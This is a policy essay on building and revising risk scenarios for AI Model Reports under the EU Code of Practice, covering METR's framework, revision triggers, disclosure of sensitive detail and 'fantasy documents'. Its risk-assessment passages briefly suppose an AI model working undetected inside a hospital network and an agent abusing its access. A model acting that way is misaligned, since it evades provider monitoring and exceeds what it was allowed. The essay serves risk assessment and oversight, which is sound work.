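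The November version includes 17 example scenarios, most of them a few sentences long, which METR marks as "not comprehensive". Four concern cyber-attacks, two concern chemical or biological weapons, and eleven concern loss of control. None concerns harmful manipulation, although the Code requires every signatory to assess it. The omission is probably deliberate, because METR left the danger levels for manipulation blank to be filled in. It is easy to spot because manipulation is a named risk. Readers of a real report could spot an empty cell in a published grid just as easily, but they would find it harder to notice a pathway missing from a plain list.

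artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the Model Report as covering how a company identified risks as well as how it analysed and reduced them. The framework lists the contents in more detail, and layered scenarios would fit into most of them.

| Part of the Model Report | What the scenarios would add |
|---|---|
| How people use the model and are expected to use it | The dimensions of the grid, and which uses the team left out |
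| Documentation of systemic risks | All the one-line scenarios, the developed pathways and full models, and the reasons for dropping the others |
| Why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin | The catch-all estimate, as one reason for the size of the margin |
| Conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold | The assumptions that each pathway depends on |
| Material changes in the risk landscape | Scenarios added, dropped or revised since the last report |

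The fourth row is perhaps the most useful. A pathway is a chain of conditions, so writing one produces a list of assumptions that would change the conclusion if they were false. The hospital pathway, for example, assumes that the provider's monitoring would notice a model working inside a network for days. If a test shows that it wouldn't, the company knows which part of its reasoning was wrong.

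### When to revise the set

According to CSET, a company has to go through the Code's risk process before it releases a new model or makes a significant update to an existing one. METR's framework adds lighter tests during development, for instance each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, and before the model gets new tools. It also calls for a full assessment of the company's most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip this for a model whose abilities, tendencies and connections have not changed since its last report.

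That exception could be a problem for scenarios, because the world can change while the model stays the same. For example, criminals may discover a new technique, or hospitals may give AI agents more access to records. The framework partly covers this by also requiring a full assessment when the assumptions behind a decision change materially, but someone has to monitor those assumptions.

The experts at the risk modelling workshop agreed that new evidence should prompt updates, and that fixed dates alone would not be enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence and the level of confidence behind each assumption, so that people can see which ones a new piece of information affects. Combining their suggestions with the cases in earlier sections gives a list of events that should make a company reopen its scenarios:

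- A much more capable model comes out, from the company or a competitor.
- The model gains a new tool, or access to a new kind of system.
- Somebody documents a new kind of attack or accident.
- A test contradicts an assumption in one of the pathways.
- An incident or a finding from open-ended testing matches nothing on the list.

A fixed date is still useful as a backstop, because an assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

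### Evaluators' time

Wisakanto and colleagues admit that their method takes a lot of time and expertise, which can make it impractical when a decision is urgent or an organisation is small. They offer versions of different depths, from a quick pass over the main groups of aspects to a full assessment that includes interactions. This is sensible, but a company under pressure to release will be tempted to choose the quick pass for the models that most need the full assessment.

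Covering many scenarios takes less time than it seems if a team does the work in the right order. In the example, the 128 one-line scenarios take 8 of the 100 days, while the two full risk models take 40. The list also stays useful longer than the risk models. A one-line scenario about an agent abusing its access will still make sense for next year's AI model, whereas most of the numbers in a risk model will need replacing.

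### Publishing dangerous detail

The details that make a scenario useful to testers can also help attackers. Workshop participants favoured sharing the general findings of risk models widely, but sharing detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies. They also thought the structure of a model is often more useful to outsiders than its numbers, and less sensitive.

A set of scenarios can be both concrete and broad if it has layers. A company can publish a list of one-line scenarios, which lets outsiders notice a missing pathway and would rarely help an attacker much. For example, in METR's scenario about biological weapons, the AI model guides a novice through genetic modification and cultivation, which makes the danger clear without explaining how to do either. The full models could help an attacker, so they can go to the AI Office alone. Sometimes the idea itself is the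 dangerous part, and a company may have good reason to leave a new idea off the public list until it has a defence.

Companies also worry about liability, because writing down a risk before they have a remedy creates evidence that they knew about it. Some workshop participants proposed legal protection for those who disclose such scenarios in good faith. Without it, a company's lawyers may well prefer a short or vague list.

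### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described a different danger, that some of the disaster plans organisations write are "fantasy documents". These describe in detail how an organisation would control an event it has no relevant experience of, and they mainly reassure regulators and the public. Oil companies had plans for cleaning up a huge tanker spill in Prince William Sound in Alaska, but when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Clarke also examined American plans to evacuate cities before a nuclear war.

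A Model Report with 128 scenarios, a grid and two simulations could be a document of this kind. Its detail and apparent completeness would both make it more convincing. The risk is greatest for loss of control, where nobody has relevant experience to plan from. A company also has more reason to impress the AI Office than to point out its own gaps.

Clarke's criticism applies to some scenarios more than others. Nobody could see the Alaskan plans fail until there was a spill, but a company can test many of the steps in a pathway before release, and the results may contradict what it wrote. So it could record what each developed scenario changed, such as a test, a safeguard or a decision about release. Scenarios that changed nothing may still be worth keeping, but if none of them changed anything, the report's purpose is probably to reassure people.

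A regulator could check this by picking a few scenarios and asking for the results they led to. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry did something similar when it asked for the national SARS plan, but only after the pandemic had happened.
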